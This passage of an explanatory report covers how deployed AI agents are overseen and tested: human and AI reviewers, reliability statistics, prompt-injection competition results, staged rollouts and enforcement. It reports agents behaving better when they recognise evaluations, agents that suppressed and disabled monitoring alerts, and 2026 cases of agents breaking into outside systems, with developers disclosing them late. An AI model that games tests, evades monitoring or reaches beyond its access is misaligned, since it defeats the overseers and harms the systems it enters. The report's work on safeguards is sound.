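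Sorting also lets reviewers slow down. If they spend five minutes on each of the 200 actions, the work takes about 17 hours, a fifth of the original load. If the extra time raises their catch rate to 95 per cent and the sorting finds nine of the ten harmful actions, only about 1.5 get through. That is better than reviewing everything quickly, provided that people use the extra time, which they may not. In a third group in Yan's experiment, an AI model decided which actions needed a person's approval. It referred all seven that went too far to the participants, who still approved 46 per cent of them.

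Companies can sort agents' actions by reversibility as well as by risk. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, suggests letting low-risk actions proceed without approval, requiring approval for risky ones and banning some others. It also recommends checkpoints that let developers reverse unwanted changes, so that they don't have to catch every mistake beforehand. This is sensible as long as the sorting accounts for small actions that add up, such as repeated payments.

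### Can another AI do the reviewing?

Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's main individual and team plans have used an AI reviewer by default. In October the company announced that it would extend this to most of its Claude apps. The reviewer, also a Claude model, sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages and files the agent has read. The agent therefore can't argue the reviewer into agreeing, and hidden text on a web page doesn't reach the reviewer directly. A fast first check flags anything suspicious, and a slower one decides whether to block it. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user.

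In Anthropic's experiment, the AI reviewer blocked 89.0 per cent of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. Testers refused about 15 per cent of the commands that the reviewer blocked, but only six of the 116 that it let through, or about 5 per cent. The commands that the AI missed were apparently harder for people to catch as well. Adding the testers' refusals to the reviewer's blocks would have raised the catch rate only to 89.6 per cent.

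The reviewer did less well on real cases. In an earlier test, it missed 17 per cent of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. In most of the misses the company examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up" some proposed code changes does not clearly permit the agent to overwrite the project's history.

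An agent and a reviewer from the same model family could easily misread such a request in the same way. This is a weakness in the advice of the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners to rely on agreement among several agents, without a person, for moderate-stakes actions. Five copies of one model may agree because they share a mistake. Reviewers can also trust other software too much. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) tests whether AI security auditors defer to a scanning tool's assurances, a machine version of automation bias.

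Hossain and colleagues instead tested a monitor that records where each file came from and does not rely on the agent's account of its work. It detected 89.2 per cent of 120 violations. When it could also block actions, the share of unsafe actions that one agent completed fell from 43.3 to 5.0 per cent. Such a monitor is less likely to make the same mistakes as the agent, but somebody has to write down what the agent may not do.

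Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, despite an experiment in which people caught so little. This makes sense if an engineer reviews a few important changes with time to think, but much less if they have already clicked through 50 requests that morning.

### Responsibility and skill

Approval can be useful even when it catches few mistakes, because it records who accepted an action. If the roofing invoice turns out to be forged, the company knows whom to ask. But Green warns that human oversight lets vendors and agencies shift the blame for a bad system onto junior staff. Holding the manager responsible is fair only if the manager had the time, information and authority to refuse, and in practice someone who must clear 1,000 requests a day has none of these.

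Green would instead require an agency to explain in writing, before using an algorithm, why it is suitable and to provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and using the algorithm would remain prohibited without approval.

People may also get worse at overseeing agents. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that long use of automation wears down the attention and expertise that oversight requires, a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. They also point out that an agent's user usually has to oversee it while trying to get something else done. Their position paper contains no new experiment, but the poor results of beginners in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fit the argument. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend rotating overseers, training them to recognise fatigue and keeping their skills in practice.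 *From Delegation to Action Approval* adds that managers should count supervision as work and leave time for it, since most of the developers found it demanding even when their workload fell.

### Which deployments can approval fix?

Human approval can help most when AI controls infrastructure, because the missing safeguard there is a person who is able and obliged to intervene. If the AI at a water plant proposes 12 changes to the chlorine level a day, an operator can spend five minutes checking each one, or an hour a day in total. The operator needs to see the plant's readings as well as the AI's request. The plant still needs physical limits on equipment such as the water main valve, where a mistake does harm within seconds.

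Payments need spending limits before they need human approval. A person can reasonably approve a flight or a roof repair, but not thousands of small purchases, and Yan's participants often accepted small purchases that nobody had asked for. A daily cap at the bank works even if the approver never reads a request. Approval is then most useful for the few payments above the cap.

Human approval cannot make a hidden background agent safe, because the person who doesn't know about it never receives an approval request. Even if an employee carefully approves everything the agent does, an employer who doesn't know about it can't decide whether to allow it, or on what terms.

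## What would prove that the controls work?

Official texts that allow a deployment only if its controls work, such as the six-agency guidance and the Chinese payment convention, rarely specify what would count as proof. Engineers who certify aircraft, trains and nuclear plants have debated this problem for decades, and their work shows how much a clean test record can prove.

### A claim that can fail

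Nobody can test the claim that "the agent is safe", because no result would clearly refute it. A testable claim specifies a failure, a tolerable rate for that failure, the conditions of the test and a judge. The three forbidden categories need different claims, for example:

| Deployment | Failure | Tolerable rate | Test conditions | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that pays invoices | A payment the owner did not authorise | 1 in 100,000 payments | Genuine and forged invoices | The bank |
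| AI that sets a water plant's chlorine dose | Over-chlorinated water leaves the plant | 1 in 10 million hours | Muddy water, broken sensors, false readings | The water regulator |
| Assistant that works overnight | Something keeps running after the user switches it off | 1 in 1,000 stops | Sub-agents running, recent updates | The device owner |

These rates are only illustrations. The error rate people will tolerate depends partly on how often the agent acts. One wrong payment in 100,000 means one every 200 years for an office that makes 500 payments a year, but one every ten days for a company that makes 10,000 a day.

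The unit used to measure reliability matters too. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) recommend a failure rate per hour for software that continuously controls a dangerous process, and the probability of failure when needed for a safety system that acts only in an emergency. They also explain that some targets are so strict because even a very low failure rate can leave a substantial risk across many hours of use. Under civil aviation's target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years.

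The judge should define what counts as a failure and set the pass mark before the test starts. Otherwise, an operator who wants to pass can reclassify a payment the controls should have blocked as a misunderstanding.

### The rule of three

Suppose that each payment has the same probability p of being wrong, and that one mistake does not make another more likely. The probability of n correct payments in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find out how large p could be after a clean run, look for the value at which such a run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

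(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If an agent completes 100 trials without a failure, the statistical rule of three puts the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its failure rate at about 3 per cent. After 300 such trials, the bound is about 1 per cent. An agent with a failure rate above the bound would have less than a 5 per cent chance of completing all the trials without a failure.

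Showing that fewer than one payment in 100,000 is wrong therefore takes about 300,000 payments without an error. A company that makes 10,000 a day could reach that number in a month, but the office would need 600 years. If one payment in the test is wrong, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and supporting the same claim takes about 474,000 payments.

### Thirty-four thousand years

Physical equipment often has much stricter targets. The strictest level of IEC 61508, an international standard for industrial safety systems, allows fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours of continuous operation. By the rule of three, an operator would need 300 million hours without a dangerous failure to show that a system meets this target, or about 34,000 years for one system. A thousand identical systems could do it in 34 years, but few plants would keep the same software that long.

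Butler and Finelli (1993) did similar calculations for aircraft at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a program has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, testers running one copy would wait more than 1.1 million years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years for the first failure.

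Fixing bugs during testing does not shorten the wait enough. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first fix and on less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended that trend and estimated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft target. Finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years, because the bugs that remain cause failures less and less often. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the bugs each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

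They also say that if testers know nothing else about a program, 1,000 hours without a failure means an even chance of another 1,000 without one. Greater confidence requires other evidence, such as a long record with very similar systems.

Some software is easier to test. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Butler and Finelli make an exception for slow systems that a computer can test quickly. If a program makes one decision a day and each simulated decision takes a tenth of a second, the million-year test takes 16 months. Such a test would suit an AI system that changes a set point once a day, if the simulation were accurate.

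Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisit their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and agree that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. The remaining doubt is whether the simulator and the software that checks the results can be trusted. They don't think one numerical limit applies to all software, but they still think some systems have targets that nobody can demonstrate before use. People can then deploy such a system with limited confidence, leave it undeployed, or openly accept a less strict target at first. That choice is a political decision about acceptable risk, which test results alone can't settle.

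Industrial standards leave the same gap. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level but acknowledges that demonstrating the high reliability required there is very difficult with this method.

### What is different about agents

The rule of three holds only if the test resembles real use. For an ordinary program, testers can record a year of normal inputs and draw samples from them. An agent that reads email also receives inputs that attackers design to make it fail. Suppose one forged invoice in a million would fool the agent. A random test of 300,000 invoices would probably miss it, but a criminal who finds it can send it every day.

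The six agencies warn that an agent may behave differently during an evaluation. If it recognised nine tests in ten and behaved perfectly in those, only 30,000 of the 300,000 clean trials would show how it normally behaves, and the upper bound would be ten times higher than the one calculated from all 300,000. The operator would not know this, because it is hard to count the tests an agent has recognised. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend varying the timing of evaluations and whether other agents are present. An operator can also make a test harder to recognise by having the agent prepare real payments for a few months while staff continue to make them, and comparing its versions with theirs.

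Updates are a third problem. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a bug fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it could be. A new AI model is a much bigger change than a bug fix. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and it had also released Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and several other models by 9 November, when it published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A newer model can also be worse on some measures. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its other recent models.

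An operator can keep the tested version for a while, but may then miss security improvements. The operator can instead repeat the tests after each update, which is affordable when a computer can run and mark them but very expensive when they need months of real payments.

### Attack rates in 2025 and 2026

Public competitions provide some of the best evidence on attackers who choose their inputs. In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people competed for prizes by trying to make agents break their rules in 44 simulated jobs. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that they made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, of which more than 62,000 (about 3.4 per cent) succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly at every type of task. When the researchers replayed a selection of successful attacks, most models broke the rules in nearly all the jobs within 10 to 100 tries.

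*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Every attack used text in material the agent read, such as an email or a web page. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Even so, 8,648 attempts succeeded. Attackers could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for, so the success rates are probably higher than a real attacker would achieve with a single message.

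Newer models have done better in some tests. In one by the security company Gray Swan, attackers' success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5 per cent against Opus 4.8 to 2.0 per cent against Opus 5, according to Anthropic's results as reported in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. Anthropic says that resistance to prompt injection improved more than any other part of Opus 5's safety as an agent. VentureBeat reported very uneven results for the earlier Opus 4.6.

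| Test | What the rate measures | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 competition, attacks typed into the chat | Share of sessions, all models | 5.7% |
| 2025 competition, attacks in material the agent read | Share of sessions, all models | 27.1% |
| 2026 competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Share of attempts | 8.5% |
| 2026 competition, Claude Opus 4.5 | Share of attempts | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment | Across 200 attempts, no safeguards | 0% |
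| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface | Within 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan test | Within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, web browser | 129 scenarios | 0% |

Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in one setting but failed more than half the time in another, so an attack rate means little without the conditions under which it was measured. A company could not use the first result to justify letting the agent operate a bank's website, because that test covered a different setting.

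A rate for one attempt also doesn't show what a persistent attacker can achieve. At 0.5 per cent per attempt, 100 independent attempts would have a 39 per cent chance of at least one success. But attempts are often not independent. Without safeguards, a single attempt against Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. At that rate, ten independent attempts would have about an 86 per cent chance of at least one success, but 200 actual attempts reached only 78.6 per cent, probably because some scenarios were much harder to attack than others. For the same reason, 200 failed attacks on one scenario are much weaker evidence that the controls work than one failed attack on each of 200 scenarios.

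No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in the browser in 129 scenarios. That is encouraging, but the rule of three still gives an upper bound of 2.3 per cent on the attack success rate, and only for attacks like those in the test. Dziemian and colleagues cite research in which attackers who adapted their methods easily beat defences with previously reported attack success rates of zero. Anthropic tests its browser agent against an automated attacker that combines known techniques, which is better than using a fixed list of attacks but doesn't cover techniques that have yet to be invented.

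Even a low attack success rate matters when agents are used heavily. If a company's agents read 10,000 outside documents a day, 1 per cent of them contain an attack, and 0.5 per cent of those attacks succeed, the company will have one successful attack every two days on average. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that developers need to limit what an agent can do as well as train the model to resist attacks.

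### Limits that hold whatever the model does

If a bank enforces a €50 limit on an agent's payments, testers can check the short program that compares each payment with the limit, without needing to know how the model reasons. They can try €49.99, €50.00 and €50.01, negative amounts, other currencies and two payments at once. Because the program is so small, mathematicians may be able to prove that it never approves more than €50.

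Littlewood and Strigini warn that such proofs apply to a description of a system, which may differ from the real one. Knight Capital, for example, had a limit that was not connected. The operator should therefore also attempt a forbidden payment through the live connection, and repeat the attempt after every change.

A separate limit can make a strict target testable. Suppose a water plant may release over-chlorinated water no more than once in 10 million hours. Demonstrating this for the AI alone would take 30 million clean hours, or about 3,400 years. The plant also has an independent shutdown with its own sensor, so the operator can test two weaker claims:

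- The AI sets a dangerous dose less than once in 1,000 hours. This takes 3,000 clean hours, or 125 days.
- The shutdown fails less than once in 10,000 emergencies. This takes 30,000 clean tests, or about 208 days at one every ten minutes.

If the two fail independently, the combined failure rate is below 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in 10 million hours. Confidence in this bound is somewhat lower than in the bound from a single test, because both bounds have to be right.

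The weak point is the assumption that the controls fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. The programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because the same inputs were difficult for all of them. Two AI models that check each other may have the same problem. A chlorine sensor and a simple switch have less in common with an AI controller, although a power surge or a determined attacker could still disable all three.

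### The written argument

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. It starts from one main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence and assumptions to each. For the office building's assistant, the main claim might be that the assistant can't lose more than €1,000 before someone stops it. The argument could run as follows:

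1. The bank refuses any payment that would take the day's total above €250. The evidence is a set of attempted overpayments, all refused.
2. The assistant can't raise that limit. The evidence is a list of its permissions and a failed attempt to change the setting.
3. The manager notices a bad payment and blocks the assistant within four days. The evidence is a series of unannounced drills, including one during the manager's holiday.
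4. The assistant has no other way to spend money. This is an assumption until someone checks every account and stored card.

Anyone who doubts the main claim can see which part of the argument to challenge. If the assistant later gets a company credit card, the fourth part fails, and the operator has to revise the argument before continuing. The argument doesn't depend on the model making few mistakes, so a model update leaves most of it intact.

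A safety case can also make weak evidence look better than it is. Littlewood and Strigini complain that people often combine different kinds of evidence informally and unconvincingly. They calculate that a long test without failures and a good development record together justify more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more. Strigini (2025) notes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses claiming that accidents are rare enough to authorise a system are often wrong, even when made in good faith.

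The chance that a safety argument is flawed can matter more than the failure rate it claims. Suppose a safety case concludes that a system fails once in 100 million hours, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the argument has a serious flaw and the true rate is once in 10,000 hours. The average rate across the two possibilities is about once in a million hours, a hundred times worse than the claim. Passing more tests of the same kind would barely lower that average, because the flaw may be in the design of the tests. A second team that tries to refute the argument would probably help more.

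### Moving forward and moving back

In a staged release, operators widen an agent's permissions as evidence accumulates, which partly answers the objection that they cannot test an agent without deploying it. The six agencies suggest rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions after unexpected behaviour.

For the office assistant, the manager could approve every payment in the first stage, let the assistant pay up to €50 alone in the second, and raise this limit to €500 in the third. Moving to the next stage might require 300 correct payments, which would be evidence of an error rate below 1 per cent. Any payment to a wrong account could send the assistant back a stage at once, and switching to a new model could restart the count.

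An unreliable assistant can pass the test if the manager restarts the count after each mistake. Suppose the assistant is promoted as soon as it makes 300 correct payments in a row. If it gets 1 per cent of payments wrong, it has only about a 5 per cent chance of getting its first 300 right, but with restarts it will eventually pass, after about 1,900 payments on average. To prevent this, the manager can fix the total number of payments in advance and count every mistake, or require a change to the assistant and a longer test after each failure.

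Moving the assistant back to an earlier stage also has to be practical. If the company has dismissed the clerk who used to pay the bills, the manager may keep the assistant in the third stage even after it has failed. Each stage therefore needs a working alternative and someone with the authority to switch to it.

### A cooling system and a chemical plant

Google's data centres went through stages like these. In 2016 a system from its AI company DeepMind recommended cooling settings, which operators applied by hand. In August 2018 DeepMind announced that AI was controlling the cooling directly. Every five minutes, the AI read thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use and chose the most efficient settings within safety limits. It discarded actions it rated as low-confidence. The data centre's own control system checked the choice before applying it, and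 operators could take over at any time.

DeepMind said that energy savings rose from 12 per cent at launch to about 30 per cent over nine months, although operators had restricted the AI to a narrower range than the equipment allowed. The announcement didn't include a failure rate. At one decision every five minutes, the AI would make about 78,000 decisions in nine months. These decisions aren't independent, because a data centre's temperature hardly changes in five minutes, so even a clean record would be weaker evidence than the same number of independent decisions, which would support a failure rate below one in 26,000. In 2022 researchers reported savings of about 9 and 13 per cent in trials of a similar method at two other facilities.

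In early 2022 the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let AI adjust valves that operators had controlled by hand in a chemical plant's distillation process. The AI ran for 35 days. Before that, the companies developed it on a simulator and checked its behaviour against past operating data, and they kept the plant's safety systems in place. The plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the system in 2023 after nearly a year of further use.

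If nothing dangerous happened in the 35 days, or 840 hours, of the trial, the rule of three supports a rate below one dangerous failure in 280 hours. A full year without one would support a rate below one in about 2,900 hours. Both limits are far higher than one in 100 million hours. The trial could still be reasonable because separate equipment would stop the process if the AI made a dangerous mistake. Both cases also involved controllers with a fixed set of actions, so they are much better precedents for narrow AI in a plant than for a language-model agent that can use any command.

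### One hundred patients in Utah

In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribes creams and other topical acne treatments to adults. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
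2. In a stage that covers 500 patients, the AI prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions every day.
3. After that, physicians review a sample each week.

Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports a starting price of $4.99 a month.

If all of the first 100 prescriptions are correct, the error rate is probably below 3 per cent. A system that gets 2 per cent wrong would still have a 13 per cent chance of completing this first stage without an error. Five hundred correct prescriptions in a row would suggest that the error rate is probably below 0.6 per cent, but by then the AI would already be prescribing without approval.

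These bounds assume that physicians catch every error. If they catch a share c of errors, the bound becomes 3/(c × n). If they catch 80 per cent, 100 clean cases exclude only error rates above about 3.8 per cent. Hossain and colleagues measured a catch rate of 45 per cent for conventional approval requests, which would raise the bound to 6.7 per cent. Physicians reviewing acne treatments would probably catch more.

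A perfect first stage is also unlikely by Nolla's own figures. The company says clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of the system's recommendations in real cases. At exactly 96 per cent, the chance of 100 agreements in a row is under 2 per cent. Two physicians can disagree about a cream without either being wrong, so the pilot needs a definition of failure that separates a harmful prescription from a reasonable difference of opinion. ASCO AI in Oncology describes the stages as depending on numbers of patients, with no required rate of agreement.

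Another Utah pilot does have pass marks. Its AI, from the company Legion, renews prescriptions and refers patients to a clinician if it detects signs such as suicidal thoughts or mania. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with more than 98 per cent of its first 250 decisions, which they review before the prescription goes to the pharmacy. They must then agree with more than 99 per cent of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. An AI with a true agreement rate of 97 per cent would have about a 13 per cent chance of passing the first test by luck. It would almost certainly fail the second, but some patients would already have received its prescriptions.

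Sampling finds rare errors slowly. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes an earlier renewal pilot in which physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then about 10 per cent at random. If one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous, reviewers sampling at that rate will see, on average, only one of the ten dangerous cases in every 10,000 renewals. Complaints and hospital records might reveal some of the other nine sooner.

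Utah has also had to decide who judges the evidence. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that the office must work with the agency that regulates the industry to approve a pilot. The office's aims include protecting the public and fostering innovation, which may conflict when a pilot's results are ambiguous. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) acknowledges that 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern in April 2026 about the earlier renewal pilot, run by the company Doctronic. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's system needs approval as a medical device.

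Nolla's strongest safeguard may be that its AI can select only from treatments that people have approved in advance, and can't prescribe pills or treat severe acne. A wrong cream would usually irritate the skin or leave the acne untreated, so a possible error rate of 3 per cent may be tolerable in a small trial. But 100 cases without an error would be far too few for a drug that could kill at the wrong dose.

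## Who enforces the prohibitions, and how are breaches found?

A test protects people only if someone stops operators who skip it. Several parties can do this, at different stages and with different sanctions.

| Layer | Who acts | When | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical refusal | Bank, operating system or online platform | Before the action takes effect | Failed action, blocked account |
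| Internal ban | Employer | Before installation or after discovery | Removal of the agent, discipline |
| Usage policy | AI company | During or after use | Warning, loss of the account |
| Supervision | Regulator | Before launch if the law requires a licence, otherwise later | Orders, fines, loss of the licence |
| Litigation | Court, if somebody sues | Usually after harm | Injunction, damages, penalties |
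| Insurance | Insurer | When it sells a policy or receives a claim | Higher price, exclusion, refused claim |

### Fast gatekeepers with their own interests

A bank can refuse a payment without proving anything in court, and can apply the same check to every payment it handles. Operating systems can act just as early. Android, for example, generally requires an app that keeps working in the background to show a notification, which makes a hidden agent harder to build.

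Gatekeepers can respond much faster than courts and are often the only enforcers who can act in time when a harm takes seconds. Chinese apps blocked the Doubao phone within days of its release, whereas Amazon's case against Perplexity was back in the lower court more than ten months after it began.

But gatekeepers also have commercial interests, and Amazon and the owners of several of those apps were keeping out a competitor. The same interests can make a gatekeeper too lenient, since a shop that profits from every sale has little reason to turn away an agent that overspends.

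One way to judge a refusal is by who would have paid for the mistake, which makes a European bank's caution easier to trust than that of a shop that loses only advertising revenue. Lawmakers could reduce this conflict of interest by making large platforms publish their criteria, apply them to their own agents and hear appeals. Platforms could still block an agent immediately and hear the appeal afterwards. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority has so far left firms to consider whether to accept agents' payments, so private firms will make the first decisions there.

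### China's notices on OpenClaw

Employers can ban an agent almost as quickly. In March 2026, China's cybersecurity emergency centre, CNCERT/CC, advised public authorities, state-owned enterprises and banks not to install the open-source agent OpenClaw on work devices, according to heise online's *AI bot hype in China*. In February, a fake software update had installed OpenClaw on programmers' computers.

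The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*, a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, describes notices sent to government agencies and state firms, including the largest banks. Some banned certain employees from installing OpenClaw on office computers and on personal phones that used the company's network. One source said a ban extended to the families of military personnel. Other notices only required approval before use.

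The state was acting mainly as an owner and employer, and it did not ban OpenClaw for everyone. At the time, Tencent and JD.com were releasing their own OpenClaw apps, and cities including Shenzhen and Wuxi were offering subsidies worth millions of yuan to startups that built on OpenClaw.

Several organisations told staff to report existing installations so that someone could check and possibly remove them. An employee who expects punishment may instead delete the agent or keep it without telling anyone. Neither report gives the number of installations found, so it is hard to judge how well the notices worked.

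A ban on a named product also goes out of date quickly. OpenClaw had already been called Clawdbot and Moltbot, and in late February the Chinese company MiniMax had launched MaxClaw, an agent built on it. An employee could read a ban on OpenClaw as allowing MaxClaw. A ban on any agent with full access to a work computer would cover both.

### What AI companies forbid

The companies that supply the models set their own rules. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies forbid customers from automating, without human review, high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure and financial activities. Google's December 2024 prohibited use policy has a similar rule for automated decisions that seriously harm people's rights in areas such as finance and employment. Anthropic's September 2025 policy forbids using its models to disrupt critical infrastructure and requires a qualified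 professional to review certain consumer uses, including some in finance and law.

OpenAI's rule comes closest to forbidding unsupervised control. Google's rule probably doesn't cover an agent that opens a water valve, because opening a valve does not normally decide anything about a person's rights. None of these versions caps what an agent may spend. The companies revise their policies often, so customers have to check the version in force.

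These rules are hard to enforce because the AI company usually can't see whether the required safeguards are in place. It can see its model write an instruction to transfer €5,000, but it normally can't see whether the bank enforces a limit, or whether an engineer is watching a pump that the model controls. The company can close the account of a customer who breaks the rules, but it loses revenue by doing so, and the customer can switch to a competitor's model.

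### Licences, labels and insurance

A regulator that issues licences can stop a deployment before it starts and can later put a firm out of business by withdrawing the licence. This works only if the firm applies. A company that needs permission to arrange loans might avoid applying by calling its agent a budgeting assistant. Financial regulators generally look at what a product does, so the company should still need a licence, but it may operate without one until somebody checks.

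Relabelling is more useful to vendors under the EU's AI Act, because an AI system's status often depends on the purpose its provider intends. A vendor could sell a pump controller as energy-saving software rather than as a safety component. The Act partly addresses this by transferring the provider's duties to a utility that changes the system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. But this may shift the burden from the vendor to a customer who knows much less about how the software works.

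Some deployments have no such supervisor. California's two bills on infrastructure failed, for instance, so no state agency there has a specific ban on unsupervised AI control to enforce.

Insurers can fill part of this gap by refusing to cover an agent without a spending cap. They can also exclude AI from coverage altogether. Since January 2026, the standard forms that many American liability insurers use have included optional exclusions for generative AI. An exclusion discourages a careful company from taking the risk, but if a careless one deploys an agent anyway and can't pay for the damage, its victims may receive nothing.

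It may also be unclear whose insurer should pay. PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that agrees with other buyers' agents on a maximum price to pay suppliers. The company using the agent could face an antitrust investigation while arguing with its AI vendor over who should have prevented the agreement.

### How breaches are found

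All of these parties first need to know that an agent is running and what it is doing. They have several ways to find out, but each misses some cases.

| Method | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identity for each agent | Which agent took an action | An agent that uses a person's login or a stolen key |
| Registry that denies access to unlisted agents | An unapproved agent that identifies itself | An agent that works through an approved user |
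| Log that the agent cannot alter | What happened on the systems it covers | Actions elsewhere, and entries that nobody reads |
| Network monitoring | Traffic to known AI services, unusual volumes | A model on local hardware, a phone on mobile data |
| Incident reports | Failures that somebody recognises and discloses | Failures that nobody notices or admits |

The most serious weakness arises when an agent uses a person's own login. Suppose the manager of an office building gives the assistant the password to the supplier portal. The portal has no agent to look up in its registry, because the visitor appears to be the manager. Its log is complete and tamper-proof, but lists every order under the manager's name. Network monitoring shows an ordinary connection from the manager's laptop.

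The remaining way to find a breach is to look for unusual behaviour. Forty orders in a minute at 3 a.m. would look suspicious, but three on a weekday afternoon would not. In the six-agency guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners explain that detection tools can similarly miss an attacker who has taken over an agent's identity until a confirmed anomaly appears, because the tools usually look for departures from normal behaviour. They also warn that attackers can steal agents' keys when organisations share them among several agents or never change them.

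It is better to give the assistant its own account, with fewer rights than the manager's and an access key that expires after a short time. The portal can then tell the two apart and cut off the assistant without locking out the manager. To make people use such accounts, the portal can require a fingerprint or a physical security key at login, since these are harder to hand to software than a password. This still doesn't stop an agent that starts work after the manager has logged in.

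Logs also have to be kept where the agent can't tamper with them. California's attorney general noted in a lawsuit against OpenAI that the company had found that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

### Who told whom?

In several cases from 2026, the public or the authorities learned about an agent's behaviour late or from someone other than its developer. All of these cases involved agents that AI companies were developing or testing.

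- **RubyGems, May.** OpenAI's agents used this public software registry to reach the internet. The registry suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). Independent security researchers made OpenAI's involvement public in September.
- **Hugging Face, July.** OpenAI says it learned that its agents had broken into this AI platform when Hugging Face told it, days later.
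- **Australia's Medicare statistics portal.** OpenAI discovered the breach itself but waited a month to tell the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox, as Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, report.
- **Google's Gemini.** Google waited nearly two months to disclose that the model had got into three companies' systems, and did so when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

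The four cases show that developers' own reports are unreliable as the main source of information. OpenAI has since apologised to Australia and said it should have shared its early findings sooner. The cases can't show how often agents escape notice, because the list includes only those that someone found.

The law leaves developers some discretion over whether to report breaches. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From the start of 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours. But all three states use similarly narrow definitions of these incidents, and Fischer and Presta find that no agent's escape has clearly met them so far. They also find no federal law that clearly requires a report.

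The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces these rules. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the company had filed no formal report on its agents' use of the RubyGems registry. OpenAI said that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm claims that they had tried to exploit security flaws.

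Whether that silence broke the law depends on what counts as a "serious" incident. Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably does not cover even the Hugging Face break-in, which caused no death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the break-in, but that future incidents may fall outside the rule. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they are not binding.

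These duties apply to companies that develop powerful models. An office that lets an agent spend without limit has no comparable duty to report its losses. Other laws cover some of the more dangerous deployments. Under the EU's NIS2 directive on network security, for example, a water utility must normally give a first warning of a significant cyber incident within 24 hours.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

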